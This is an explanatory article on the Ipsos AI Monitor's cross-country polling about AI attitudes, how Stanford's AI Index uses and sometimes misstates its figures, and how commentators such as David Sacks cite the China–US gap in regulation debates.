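# Ipsos AI polling in the Stanford AI Index and in AI policy debates

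## What does the Ipsos AI Monitor measure?

The Ipsos AI Monitor is a yearly survey of what adults in about 30 countries think and feel about artificial intelligence. Ipsos, a market-research and polling company based in Paris, runs it on Global Advisor, an online platform it uses to ask people in many countries the same questions at once. The survey asks how well people believe they understand AI, whether they see more good than harm in products that use it, how those products make them feel, whether they trust the companies involved, and what they expect to happen to their jobs. Many readers learn of the results from the AI Index, the yearly report on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The Index takes most of its worldwide opinion figures from Ipsos.

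The World Economic Forum commissioned the first wave from Ipsos and published the results on 5 January 2022 in *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds*. Ipsos conducted the interviews in late 2021, according to its *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*, but labels the wave 2022, after the year of publication. Ipsos has run four more waves since.

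| Wave | Fieldwork | Countries | Adults interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 November–3 December 2021 | 28 | 19,504 |
| 2023 | 26 May–9 June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 |
| 2024 | 19 April–3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 |
| 2025 | 21 March–4 April 2025 | 30 | 23,216 |
| 2026 | 2026 | 32 | 23,532 |

The countries surveyed change from wave to wave, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China, for instance, was absent in 2023 and 2025.

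Ipsos also runs other AI polls that are easy to confuse with the Monitor. In autumn 2025 it surveyed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google (Ipsos, 2026). It also supplies the American respondents for *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a series by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Those respondents belong to KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos recruits by drawing postal addresses at random, a quite different method from the Monitor's.

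### The questions

Most of the quoted figures come from one block of the questionnaire, which asks respondents how much they agree with each of a series of statements. In the first wave, Ipsos opened the block by defining AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes this definition, while the reports on the next three waves print only the agree-or-disagree question. The published percentage combines respondents who agree strongly with those who agree somewhat, so mild and strong unease count equally.

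To measure knowledge, the Monitor asks people whether they agree with the statement "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is". On average, 64% agreed in 2022 and 67% in each of the next three waves. People are rating their own understanding, which the survey doesn't test. They are less confident about specific uses of AI, and in 2025 only 52% said they knew which types of products and services use it.

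The table gives the exact wording of five other statements and paraphrases of two more questions. A dash means Ipsos reported no figure for that year.

| Share who agree, or who think it likely (country average) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks" | 52% | 54% | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" | 39% | 52% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
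| "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me excited" | – | 54% | 53% | 52% | 51% |
| "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data" | – | 50% | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| "Products and services using artificial intelligence should have to disclose that use" | – | – | – | 79% | 80% |
| Such products will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
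| AI is likely to replace my current job in the next five years (workers only) | – | 36% | 36% | 36% | 35% |

Nearly all of these statements concern "products and services", meaning things a person might buy or use. Someone who likes a streaming service's recommendations but worries about autonomous weapons has no obvious way to express that worry. On the benefits question, 56% agreed and 30% disagreed in the 2025 wave (Ipsos, 2025), which leaves about one respondent in seven with no view either way.

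The Ipsos AI Monitor treats nervousness and excitement as two separate statements, and a respondent can agree with both or with neither. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asks people to weigh concern against excitement in a single question. The 2026 Ipsos averages of 50% nervous and 51% excited therefore do not describe two opposing camps. They also don't prove much overlap, because they add up to only 101%. In Thailand in 2025, however, 79% were excited and 58% were nervous, so at least 37% must have agreed with both statements. In Japan, 46% were excited and 29% were nervous, so at least a quarter agreed with neither.

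Ipsos asks only employed respondents (14,782 of 22,816 in 2023) how likely AI is to change the way they do their current job within five years, and how likely it is to replace that job. In 2023, 57% expected change and 36% expected replacement. Ipsos also asks whether AI will make people's own jobs and their country's job market better or worse. In 2025, workers were more optimistic about their own jobs than respondents overall were about the job market: 38% of workers thought AI would improve their job and 16% thought it would make it worse, while 31% of all respondents expected a better job market and 35% a worse one.

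### The samples

For the 2026 wave, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults under 75, about 1,000 in some countries and about 500 in the others. Respondents come from online panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys, so they are not a random sample of the population. The minimum age varies by country. In 2025 it was 16 in most countries, 18 in several (including the United States and Canada), 20 in Thailand, and 21 in Indonesia and Singapore. India is the main exception to online interviewing. The first wave used an online sample there, but in each of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 waves Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 people, about 1,800 of them face to face.

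Ipsos then weights each country's answers so that the sample matches the demographic profile in the latest census. Weighting can give more influence to, say, the few older women in a sample. It cannot bring in people whom the panel never reached, and Ipsos is open about where that matters. For the 2024 wave, which like the 2026 one had 32 countries and included China, Ipsos (2024) sorted them as follows:

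- **Representative of the general adult population under 75:** eleven European countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Great Britain, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), together with the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.
- **More urban, more educated and/or more affluent than the population:** in Asia, China, Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore; in Latin America, Brazil, Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Peru; and also Turkey, South Africa and Ireland. Ipsos advises reading these results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population.
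- **India:** a large subset of the urban population, from the higher and middle social classes.

Ipsos gives each country's result a credibility interval of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. This serves the same purpose as a margin of error, which assumes a random sample. The intervals are slightly wider than the 3.1 and 4.4 points that the textbook formula gives for random samples of those sizes, but they still cover only chance variation. If people who join survey panels like technology more than other people do, the intervals will not account for that bias. A change between two waves is subject to the uncertainty in both results, which is about 5 points where Ipsos interviews 1,000 people and 7 points where it interviews 500.

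### The country average

Ipsos' headline figure is the mean of the country results, with no adjustment for population, and Ipsos warns that it "is not intended to suggest a total result". In 2024, for example, 83% of respondents in China and 45% in Ireland agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The mean of the two results is 64%. Weighted by population, the average would be just under 83%, because China has about 1.4 billion people and Ireland a little over 5 million.

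In a 32-country wave, every country counts equally, whatever its size. It is therefore wrong to say that "51% of people worldwide are excited about AI", because the survey omits most of the world's countries and the 51% is an average of national results. Averaging partly cancels out chance errors in different countries. Based on Ipsos' own intervals, these errors should shift a 32-country mean by less than one point. The choice of countries can matter more. Without China, for example, the 2024 average on the benefits question falls from 55% to 54%.

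### Where people are nervous and where they are excited

Few countries are close to the 2026 averages of 50% nervous, 51% excited and 55% seeing more benefits than drawbacks. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. In Britain, 62% are nervous and 29% are excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), which groups it with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand as anxious English-speaking countries.

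The 2025 results differed widely between countries. More people were nervous than excited in Canada (64% nervous, 31% excited), the United States (64% and 38%) and Australia (67% and 40%). The reverse was true in Indonesia (43% and 80%) and South Korea (40% and 69%). Results also varied within Asia. In India, 65% were nervous and 65% were excited, while the Japanese were the least nervous of all but not especially excited.

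Part of this gap probably comes from the samples. In most of the enthusiastic countries, Ipsos reaches mainly urban, educated or affluent people, and those groups like AI more. In Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), 61% of people with high incomes were excited, against 50% of those with low incomes, and the difference by education was similar. But sampling is unlikely to have produced the divide, because differences of 11 or 12 points cannot easily account for the 49 points between Indonesia and Canada. South Korea, where Ipsos considers its sample representative, is also among the most excited countries, while Ireland, where the sample leans urban and affluent, is among the most nervous.

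Ipsos has looked for other explanations. It found that the median age of each country's population did not account for the pattern. In 2025 it added a question on whether people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and suggested that the very low American figure, 31%, could explain some of the nervousness there. Japan and India don't fit this explanation well. In Japan, 32% trust the government but only 29% are nervous, while in India both figures are 65%. Ipsos found economic expectations more promising, since the countries most excited about AI tend to be those that most expect it to help their economies. But this is a correlation among some 30 countries, and the influence could run either way, since people who already like AI may expect more from it for that reason.

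### The rise between 2022 and 2023

Nervousness has changed sharply only once, when the country average rose 13 points, from 39% in the first wave to 52% in the second. The two waves covered different sets of countries, but among the 24 countries that Ipsos compared directly, the rise was 12 points, and nervousness increased in every one. India took part in both waves, but Ipsos left it out of the comparison. The largest increases were in Italy (24 points) and France (19 points). The increases in Japan and Spain (3 points each) and South Africa (1 point) were too small to distinguish from chance.

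OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two waves, and Ipsos treats the release as the cause of the rise, calling it an "earthquake". The timing fits, and the rise was broad, which suggests a cause that reached many countries at once. But the survey has only two readings, 18 months apart, and can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other AI news in the period. The questionnaire also changed. The 2022 list had no statement about excitement and included one about AI making life easier, and the other statements in a list can affect how people respond to each one.

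In the same 24 countries, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 3 points, and the share who expected it to change their daily lives profoundly within a few years rose by 7. The share who said they knew which products use AI hardly changed. On these figures, people had come to expect more from AI and were more uneasy about it, but did not feel much better informed.

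In 2024, when nervousness stood at 50%, Ipsos asked whether it had peaked as people grew used to AI or had only levelled off before rising again. The two waves since then, at 53% and 50%, show no sustained rise. Opinion within a country can still change while the average stays steady. In Britain, excitement fell by 8 points between 2025 and 2026, more than chance would readily explain in samples of about 1,000, and the share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

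## How does the AI Index use the Ipsos figures, and do they match?

The AI Index is a yearly compilation of data on artificial intelligence, covering research, technical performance, investment, jobs, education, law and public opinion. A steering committee of academics and industry figures oversees it at Stanford HAI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the ninth edition, has more than 400 pages, including a 25-page chapter on public opinion.

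For that chapter, Stanford HAI gathers surveys by other organisations and presents their results in its own charts. It also works directly with Ipsos. Matt Carmichael, who wrote the introduction to Ipsos' report on the 2025 wave, is a named contributor to the chapter, and Ipsos has given Stanford HAI data for China that are not in the Ipsos report.

### Four editions

Stanford HAI has used the Monitor in every edition of the AI Index since 2023. *Public Opinion* (2023), the chapter in that year's edition, presented the Monitor's first wave alongside polls by Pew and by Gallup with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, and a survey of natural language processing researchers. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) included the contrast Ipsos found between Chinese and American opinion among its ten main findings.

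A year later, Stanford HAI had two Ipsos waves to compare. Its *Public Opinion* (2024) has eight charts drawn from Ipsos, and the first highlight is the rise in nervousness from 39% to 52%. Stanford HAI also wrote there that the share expecting AI to change their lives dramatically had grown from 60% to 66% "over the last year", but the two rounds of interviews were 18 months apart. The chapter also used a University of Toronto survey on ChatGPT in 21 countries, including two that the Monitor did not cover, Kenya and Pakistan.

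The 2025 edition relied most heavily on Ipsos. Its chapter *Public Opinion* (Capstick, 2025) took 11 of its 16 charts from the Monitor, its only source on opinion outside the United States. The other five came from an American Automobile Association poll on self-driving cars and an academic survey of local American officials.

Stanford HAI added surveys in 2026, but eight of the 11 charts in the section on worldwide opinion and four of the chapter's ten highlights still come from the Monitor.

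| Edition | Newest Monitor wave | Time from interviews to publication | Other main sources in the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2022 | 16 months | Pew; Gallup and Lloyd's Register Foundation; language-processing researchers |
| April 2024 | 2023 | 10 months | University of Toronto; Pew; mentions of AI models on Twitter |
| April 2025 | 2024 | 11 months | American Automobile Association; local US officials |
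| April 2026 | 2025 | 12 months | Pew; University of Melbourne with KPMG; a Google–Ipsos survey; a survey of all 50 US states; Elon University; a panel of AI experts |

### What the Index leaves out

The appendix to the 2025 edition omits the Ipsos methodology "for the sake of brevity" and refers readers to the survey itself. The 2026 edition has almost the same sentence, with links to five Ipsos reports. Space was not limited in that appendix, which lists several hundred job skills that a labour-market company counts as AI skills.

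Readers who rely only on the Index therefore miss Ipsos' warnings that many of its samples are more urban and affluent than the population, and that its average is not a total for the world. The second omission has affected how the figures are described. Capstick called the rise from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024 a change in "the proportion of the global population" that sees more benefits than drawbacks. The figures are means of national results from two different sets of countries, 28 in 2022 and 32 in 2024.

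Stanford HAI warns in a footnote on the University of Melbourne's survey of employees that online samples can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. Most of the Monitor's samples in emerging economies have the same weakness, but the footnotes to the Ipsos charts cover only Chinese data and rounding. A reader comparing the two surveys could easily conclude that the Monitor is more representative.

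The Index also simplifies some of the questions. Ipsos asks whether AI will make things better, make them worse or leave them the same, but Stanford HAI often gives only the share answering "better". In 2024 it headed one highlight "The public is pessimistic about AI's economic impact", partly because only 34% expected AI to improve their country's economy. Ipsos printed all three answers for the 2025 wave, in which 34% again expected AI to improve the economy, 23% expected it to make the economy worse and 32% expected no change. Optimists about the economy therefore outnumbered pessimists, while opinion on the job market was slightly more negative than positive.

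### The rise from 55% to 59%

The first highlight in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) is that "AI optimism is rising, but so is anxiety". As evidence, the chapter cites a rise from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 on the benefits question. Its main text and first chart also give 59%, but Ipsos' own figure for 2025 is 56%. The Index's co-chairs repeat in their opening message that optimism rose in 2025.

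The two averages cover slightly different countries. Ipsos published results for 30 countries in 2025, without China, while the Index's charts show 31. According to a footnote, Ipsos provided the Chinese data for that year, which "may not appear in their published reports". Readers therefore cannot check the Chinese results against the Ipsos report. The footnote also does not give the sample size or interview dates for China.

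China is one of the most enthusiastic countries, so including it raises the average, but by much less than three points. Stanford HAI puts the Chinese increase since 2022 at 9 points, which would take the share from 78% to about 87%. The country results that Ipsos printed for 2025 add up to 1,679, which gives a mean of 56.0% for 30 countries. With China at 87%, the mean of 31 countries is

(1,679 + 87) ÷ 31 = 57.0%.

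The Chinese figure may be unreliable, because Stanford HAI includes the 9-point increase in a list of European countries. But even if everyone interviewed in China had agreed, the average would have been only 57.4%. For the average to round to 59%, China would have needed a result of about 135%.

Most of the other figures in the same chart closely match Ipsos' own. The chart shows the 2025 results for 11 statements, and nine are within one point of Ipsos' published average, which is about the difference that adding China would make. Nervousness, for example, is 52% in the Index and 53% in the Ipsos report. The only other large gap is on "I trust people not to discriminate or show bias", which is 55% in the Index and 45% in the Ipsos report. Including China cannot explain that gap either, since a Chinese result of 100% would raise the average only to about 47%.

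Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI's figure for the average share who think AI will improve their own job also looks too high, at 40% against 38% in the Ipsos report. China could account for the difference only if about 94% of Chinese workers had said AI would improve their job, and in 2024 only 62% did.

Stanford HAI does not explain these differences in the chapter, though it has corrected other parts since April. In the first version, experts forecast that generative AI would assist 80% of American work hours by 2030. The figure in the August copy of the full report is 18%. Stanford HAI also replaced a chart on innovation and regulation printed beside a paragraph about jobs. The 59% figure was still in the August copy and is also on the chapter's web page, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026).

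Optimism rose between 2024 and 2025, but by less than half as much as the Index reports. All 30 countries in the 2025 wave had also taken part in 2024, and the mean share of respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks went from 54.4% to 56.0%. The share increased in 18 countries, fell in five and stayed the same in seven. The largest increases, of 7 points, were in Singapore, Malaysia and the Netherlands, and the largest fall, of 8 points, was in Colombia.

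The 2026 wave reversed the rise. The last row of this table uses only the 28 countries with comparable results in all three years:

| Share seeing more benefits than drawbacks | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2026 edition | 55% | 59% | – |
| Country average published by Ipsos | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Mean of the same 28 countries | 54.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |

Ipsos found that the share fell in 17 of these 28 countries in 2026. Judging by the intervals Ipsos gives for single countries, chance could move a 28-country mean by a little over one point between waves. The rise of 1.5 points and the fall of 1.9 are both somewhat larger than that, so they are probably small but real changes in the panels' answers, although they nearly cancel out over the two years.

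Whether optimism has grown in Britain depends on the years compared. Stanford HAI lists Britain among the countries where optimism has grown, correctly citing a 5-point increase between 2022 and 2025. But the British share had already begun to fall by 2025, and in 2026 it returned to exactly its 2022 level.

### India and the rise in nervousness

The first highlight's other claim, that anxiety is growing, is also based on a small change. Stanford HAI gives the rise in average nervousness between 2024 and 2025 as 2 points in one place and 3 points two pages later. The 2-point figure matches the average that includes China, and the 3-point figure matches the averages Ipsos published. Across the 30 countries included in both years, the rise was 2.0 points. Ipsos described nervousness as "mostly flat year over year", and in 2026 the average returned to 50%.

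India alone accounts for almost a quarter of the 2-point rise in nervousness. Nervousness there rose 14 points, from 51% to 65%, and Stanford HAI made this the chapter's third highlight because it was the sharpest rise of any country surveyed. The figures match Ipsos's, and the second-largest rise was 11 points, in Hungary.

However, starting from 2024 makes the increase look larger. In 2023, 58% of Indians were nervous. That share fell by 7 points in 2024 and then rose by 14, for a net increase of 7 points over two years. An Indian sample of about 2,200 people should be accurate to within 2 or 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either change.

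A change in survey mode cannot explain them either, because Ipsos (2024) interviewed most of its Indian respondents face to face, as it did in the waves before and after. The samples behind the 14-point rise therefore had the same design.

Indians became more positive about AI on three other questions between 2024 and 2025. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 62% to 67%, the share who trusted companies using AI with their personal data rose from 60% to 66%, and the share who were excited rose by 2 points. Ipsos has not explained why nervousness rose so much more.

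The next wave cannot show whether the rise lasted, because Ipsos changed its Indian sample in 2026. In its report on the Indian results, Ipsos (2026) says it interviewed 1,000 people online, all from the most affluent class in the standard Indian classification of consumers. Earlier samples also included lower classes, and most of those interviews were in person. In its international report for 2026, Ipsos accordingly marks every earlier Indian figure "N/A". A change in the nervousness figure in 2026 would show only that affluent Indians who answer online surveys differ from the broader group interviewed in 2025.

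The first wave has the same problem. India's sample then consisted of 500 people on Ipsos' online platform, according to Adgully's *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*. The Monitor has therefore used three different Indian samples in five waves. Stanford HAI left India out of its chart of changes between 2022 and 2023. In the next edition, Capstick included India in a comparison of 2022 with 2024 and named it as one of three countries where the share of people who expected AI to change daily life fell or stayed the same. Because the sample had changed from online to mostly face-to-face, that result is weak evidence of whether Indian opinion had changed.

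### A year's delay

Ipsos usually interviews people in spring and publishes in early summer, while the Index comes out in April, so each edition appears shortly before its newest Ipsos figures go out of date. The delay mattered most in the 2023 edition. Stanford HAI published it in April, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, but all its Ipsos interviews dated from late 2021. Only weeks later, Ipsos measured a level of nervousness 13 points higher than the one in that edition.

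The 2026 edition had a similar but smaller problem, because its Monitor figures were a year old. Ipsos (2026) conducted the next round of interviews between 20 March and 3 April 2026, so it had finished or nearly finished them when Stanford HAI announced that optimism was rising. The new results appeared two months later and showed that the small increase of 2025 had disappeared. From early summer until the following April, anyone who wants the latest Monitor figures has to get them from Ipsos.

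## Who cites the figures, and what do they argue from them?

In Ipsos's spring 2024 Monitor survey, 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025) listed both figures among the highlights of its opinion chapter. By January 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had cited them at least twice, first to explain why Americans distrust AI and later to argue against state regulation of AI.

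### The gap between China and the United States

The gap was about as wide in the other waves for which Ipsos published a Chinese figure. The Chinese result for 2026 comes from a Malay Mail press report (2026).

| Share seeing more benefits than drawbacks | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | – | 83% | – | 85% |
| United States | 35% | 37% | 39% | 42% | 38% |
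| Gap in percentage points | 43 | – | 44 | – | 47 |

The gap is probably narrower than it looks, because the Chinese sample is mainly urban and educated. The American share rose by 7 points between 2022 and 2025, more than chance would readily explain. Chance could explain the 4-point fall in 2026 and the net rise of 3 points since 2022.

### Sacks's argument

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He offered the 83% and the 39% as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed the American debate. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies organisations that warn of an AI catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt documents hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a few donors in effective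 altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good. The largest donor on her account is Open Philanthropy, the organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks claimed that this money had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign.

Sacks returned to the figures in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. This time he was worried about the consequences of pessimism. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports that Sacks feared the United States could lose to China if the states passed "1,200 different AI laws". Sacks also objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. He thought worries about job losses far exceeded anything in the current employment numbers (Fortune, 2026).

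American companies lead much of the industry, yet Americans see less good in AI products than people in most countries Ipsos surveys. Hundreds of organisations with overlapping donors and a frightening message may plausibly explain part of this, even if the donors are sincere. Frightened voters are also more likely to support restrictive laws, and a company that must satisfy dozens of different state laws has costs that a Chinese competitor does not. Those costs matter more when the American lead is small, and Bove notes that some Chinese models already match or beat Western ones on certain reasoning tasks.

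Sacks does accept some rules. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well, he called for "permissionless innovation" with targeted measures against particular risks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Five weeks earlier, the AI company Anthropic had proposed letting the government block the release of advanced models that fail independent safety tests. In a 2026 conversation published by All-In, the podcast he co-hosts, Sacks called regulators "the supporting players" and said entrepreneurs must be the main characters.

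### The replies

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work rests on the belief that science and technology have greatly improved human life. It said AI has enormous potential but also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. This defends the organisation's motives but does not show whether its grants have changed what Americans think.

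Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about human extinction. If the donors' campaign had shaped public opinion, the public's fears should look more like theirs. He also said the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map are more fragmented than she and Sacks suggest, and pointed out that a risk is no less real because rich people believe in it.

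Ipsos's American results give Adelstein partial support. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which uses the 2026 wave, majorities of Americans expect AI to worsen online disinformation and the job market. Americans are more likely than people in any of the other 31 countries to think AI will damage their economy. But many Americans also share the donors' central worry that AI is a danger to humanity as a whole, according to the same article. The survey cannot show where they picked up that worry.

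Bove himself objects that unease about AI crosses party lines. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has also called for limits on data centres, and members of both parties on a House committee broadly agreed that AI could put schoolchildren at risk. Ipsos likewise finds that neither party has a significant advantage with voters on AI.

### Does the evidence fit?

If a campaign had turned Americans against AI, as Sacks suggests, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in it should have fallen. Instead, it rose in every wave from 2022 to 2025, including the one published five months before his post on X. The gap with China was already 43 points in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and had grown by only one point in the survey Sacks quotes. The series starts in 2021, so it cannot rule out that some of the $1 billion had an effect before then.

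He could answer that American optimism would have risen faster without the campaign. The 2024 wave gives this some support. From 2022 to 2024, the American share grew by 4 points, compared with 8 in Canada and Britain and 10 in France and Germany. By 2025 the pattern was much weaker, as the American increase since 2022 had reached 7 points, more than Britain's 5 and close to Canada's 8.

Results from other countries are a further problem for Sacks's argument. In 2024, people in the Netherlands (36%) and Belgium (38%) saw less benefit in AI than Americans did, and people in Canada (40%) and France (41%) saw only slightly more. Sacks described the publicity campaign as global, so he might say that it reached those countries too. But then it would not explain anything specific to the United States, and comparing the United States with China alone would be a poor way to detect it.

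The figures do little to support his Davos argument either. Countries that are more optimistic about AI products are not obviously better at building AI. In 2024, the optimistic share was 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, neither of which is a leading AI developer, and about half as high in the United States, which is. Sacks may still be right that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down, but that depends on what the laws require and what compliance costs, and Ipsos asks about neither.

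### How Ipsos explains the differences

Ipsos offers two explanations that compete with Sacks's, trust in government and expectations for the economy. Booth (2025) wrote in the Guardian article *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* that the split between "wonder" and "worry" seemed to correlate with people's trust in their governments to regulate AI.

In Ipsos's 2025 report, countries where more people trust the government to regulate AI responsibly, such as Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%), also tend to have more people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, but on the whole people there are no less nervous about it. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between trust and the share who see more benefits than drawbacks is 0.78, while the correlation between trust and nervousness is 0.04. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect step,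 and 0 that they are unrelated.

The first of these correlations bears directly on Sacks's claim. The American trust figure was 31%, the lowest in the survey. A straight line fitted to all 30 countries predicts that, at that level of trust, about 39% of Americans would see more benefits than drawbacks. The actual share was 42%. On this measure Americans are, if anything, slightly more positive than their low trust predicts, so there is no unusual American shortfall for propaganda to explain.

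Expectations about the national economy follow the same pattern. Capstick reports that in 2024, 72% of Chinese respondents thought AI would improve their country's economy, while fewer than a quarter of Americans did. People who expect AI to make their country richer have an obvious reason to view it favorably.

These correlations between countries, like the gap with China, do not establish a cause. People in some countries are more likely to agree with any statement in a poll, which would raise the first correlation and could hide a real link between distrust and nervousness. The published trust figures also omit China, so they cover only one side of Sacks's comparison.

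Ipsos has suggested other reasons for the American mood. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* links it to a general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Americans may also have seen fewer benefits so far. In the U.S., 49% of workers say AI has saved them time at work, against an average of 62% across the 32 countries. Ipsos' *Why do we worry so much about AI?* offers a "pet theory" that Americans worry about immediate, personal harms, such as losing their privacy. A good explanation probably also has to cover the other anxious English-speaking countries.

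### Public unease as a case for regulation

Other writers treat public worry as a reason to regulate. Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025), in *Ipsos Global Survey*, argue that people will trust AI only if governments set suitable guardrails. Paul Samson is president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Sean Simpson is a senior vice president at Ipsos. The three compare the present mood to the shock in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. People lost trust in the internet then but later regained it. The three attribute the recovery to better accountability and to greater awareness and control among users.

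Their figures come from a different survey, which CIGI and Carleton University ran with Ipsos in 16 countries. It is easy to mistake for the Monitor because the two have similar titles and subjects. Half of all respondents said they trusted AI. The share was three-quarters in the Middle East and Africa and less than a third in North America and Western Europe. A clear majority wanted governments to regulate AI's development and use.

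Support for regulation was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, where people were also the most positive about AI. Similarly, in the 2025 Monitor, Indonesians saw more benefit in AI than people in any other country in Ipsos's report, and they were also the most likely to say that companies should have to disclose their use of it (91%, compared with 79% of Americans). A country's score on the benefits question is therefore weak evidence of whether its people want strict rules.

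Some organisations report the Monitor's results without drawing a policy conclusion. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit that supports academic research, summarised the 2026 wave on one of its websites and directed readers to the full Ipsos report. Its summary included results that rarely come up in the argument about China. On average, 49% of respondents thought the potential benefits of AI outweighed its environmental costs, while 39% disagreed. The summary also reported that 46% said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers.

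### What gets lost in press coverage

News stories by Roytburg and Bove repeated Sacks's figures without naming Ipsos. Roytburg also left out the year of the survey. Bove credited Stanford HAI and said the research had come out the previous year, which was true of the Index, but Ipsos had finished the interviews more than 20 months before Davos. Both stories described the question as being about AI in general, when Ipsos had asked about products and services that use AI. The newer American figure of 42% would hardly have changed the contrast with China, but it would have shown that American opinion had been improving.

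Coverage of the 2026 Index had similar problems. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) led with the gap between AI experts and the American public, and nearly all the figures in its opening paragraphs came from Pew Research Center surveys. It reported, for example, that 69% of experts but only 21% of the public expected AI to benefit the economy. It did not mention that Pew had collected those answers between August and October 2024, although Stanford HAI gives the dates in a footnote. The other Pew survey of Americans in that footnote covered 5,023 adults in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025). A reader in April 2026 could easily have mistaken these results for current opinion.

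The Next Web printed two Ipsos figures without naming the company, the 31% of Americans and 81% of Singaporeans who trust their own government to regulate AI. In the next sentence it wrote that "globally, 41% of Americans" thought federal regulation would not go far enough. Stanford HAI had written "nationally", and the number comes from a survey of the 50 US states. The article then attributed a finding about trust in the European Union to "a separate Pew survey", so readers might credit Pew with the earlier numbers as well.

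Journalists who work directly from Ipsos's reports attribute and date the figures better. Malay Mail named the AI Monitor 2026 as its source and published within weeks of the interviews' release. But it called the 32-country mean a "global average" and reported that AI had saved time for 82% of "Malaysians", although Ipsos's sample in Malaysia is more urban and educated than the country's population.

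## How do the Ipsos results compare with other polls?

Three other large international surveys measured opinion on AI in 2025, and their results can differ from the Monitor's by 20 points or more for the same country. Pew surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Google commissioned a 21-country survey from Ipsos, the third in a yearly series. The University of Melbourne, with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 47 countries and asked employees about AI at work.

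| Survey | Countries | Respondents | How they answer | Typical question | Latest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 32 | Mostly members of online panels | Online | Agree or disagree with a statement | Spring 2026 |
| Google–Ipsos | 21 | Online panels; a probability sample in the US | Online | Choose between opposing statements | Autumn 2025 |
| Pew | 25 | National samples of adults | Telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, standing panels in the US and Australia | More concerned, more excited, or both equally | Spring 2025 (US: June 2026) |
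| Melbourne–KPMG | 47 | 48,340 people | Online | Use of AI at work and trust in it | 2025 |

For the Google survey, Ipsos drew its American respondents from the randomly recruited KnowledgePanel. In other countries it used ordinary online panels and "river" sampling, which means inviting people to take a survey while they browse other websites. Pew's latest figures for all 25 countries are from 2025, so that is the best year for a comparison, although Pew polled Americans on AI again in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

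### Excited, concerned or both

Pew asks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and offers three answers. In June 2025, 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned, 50% were more concerned than excited, and 38% were equally concerned and excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). About ten weeks earlier, the Monitor found 38% of Americans excited and 64% nervous.

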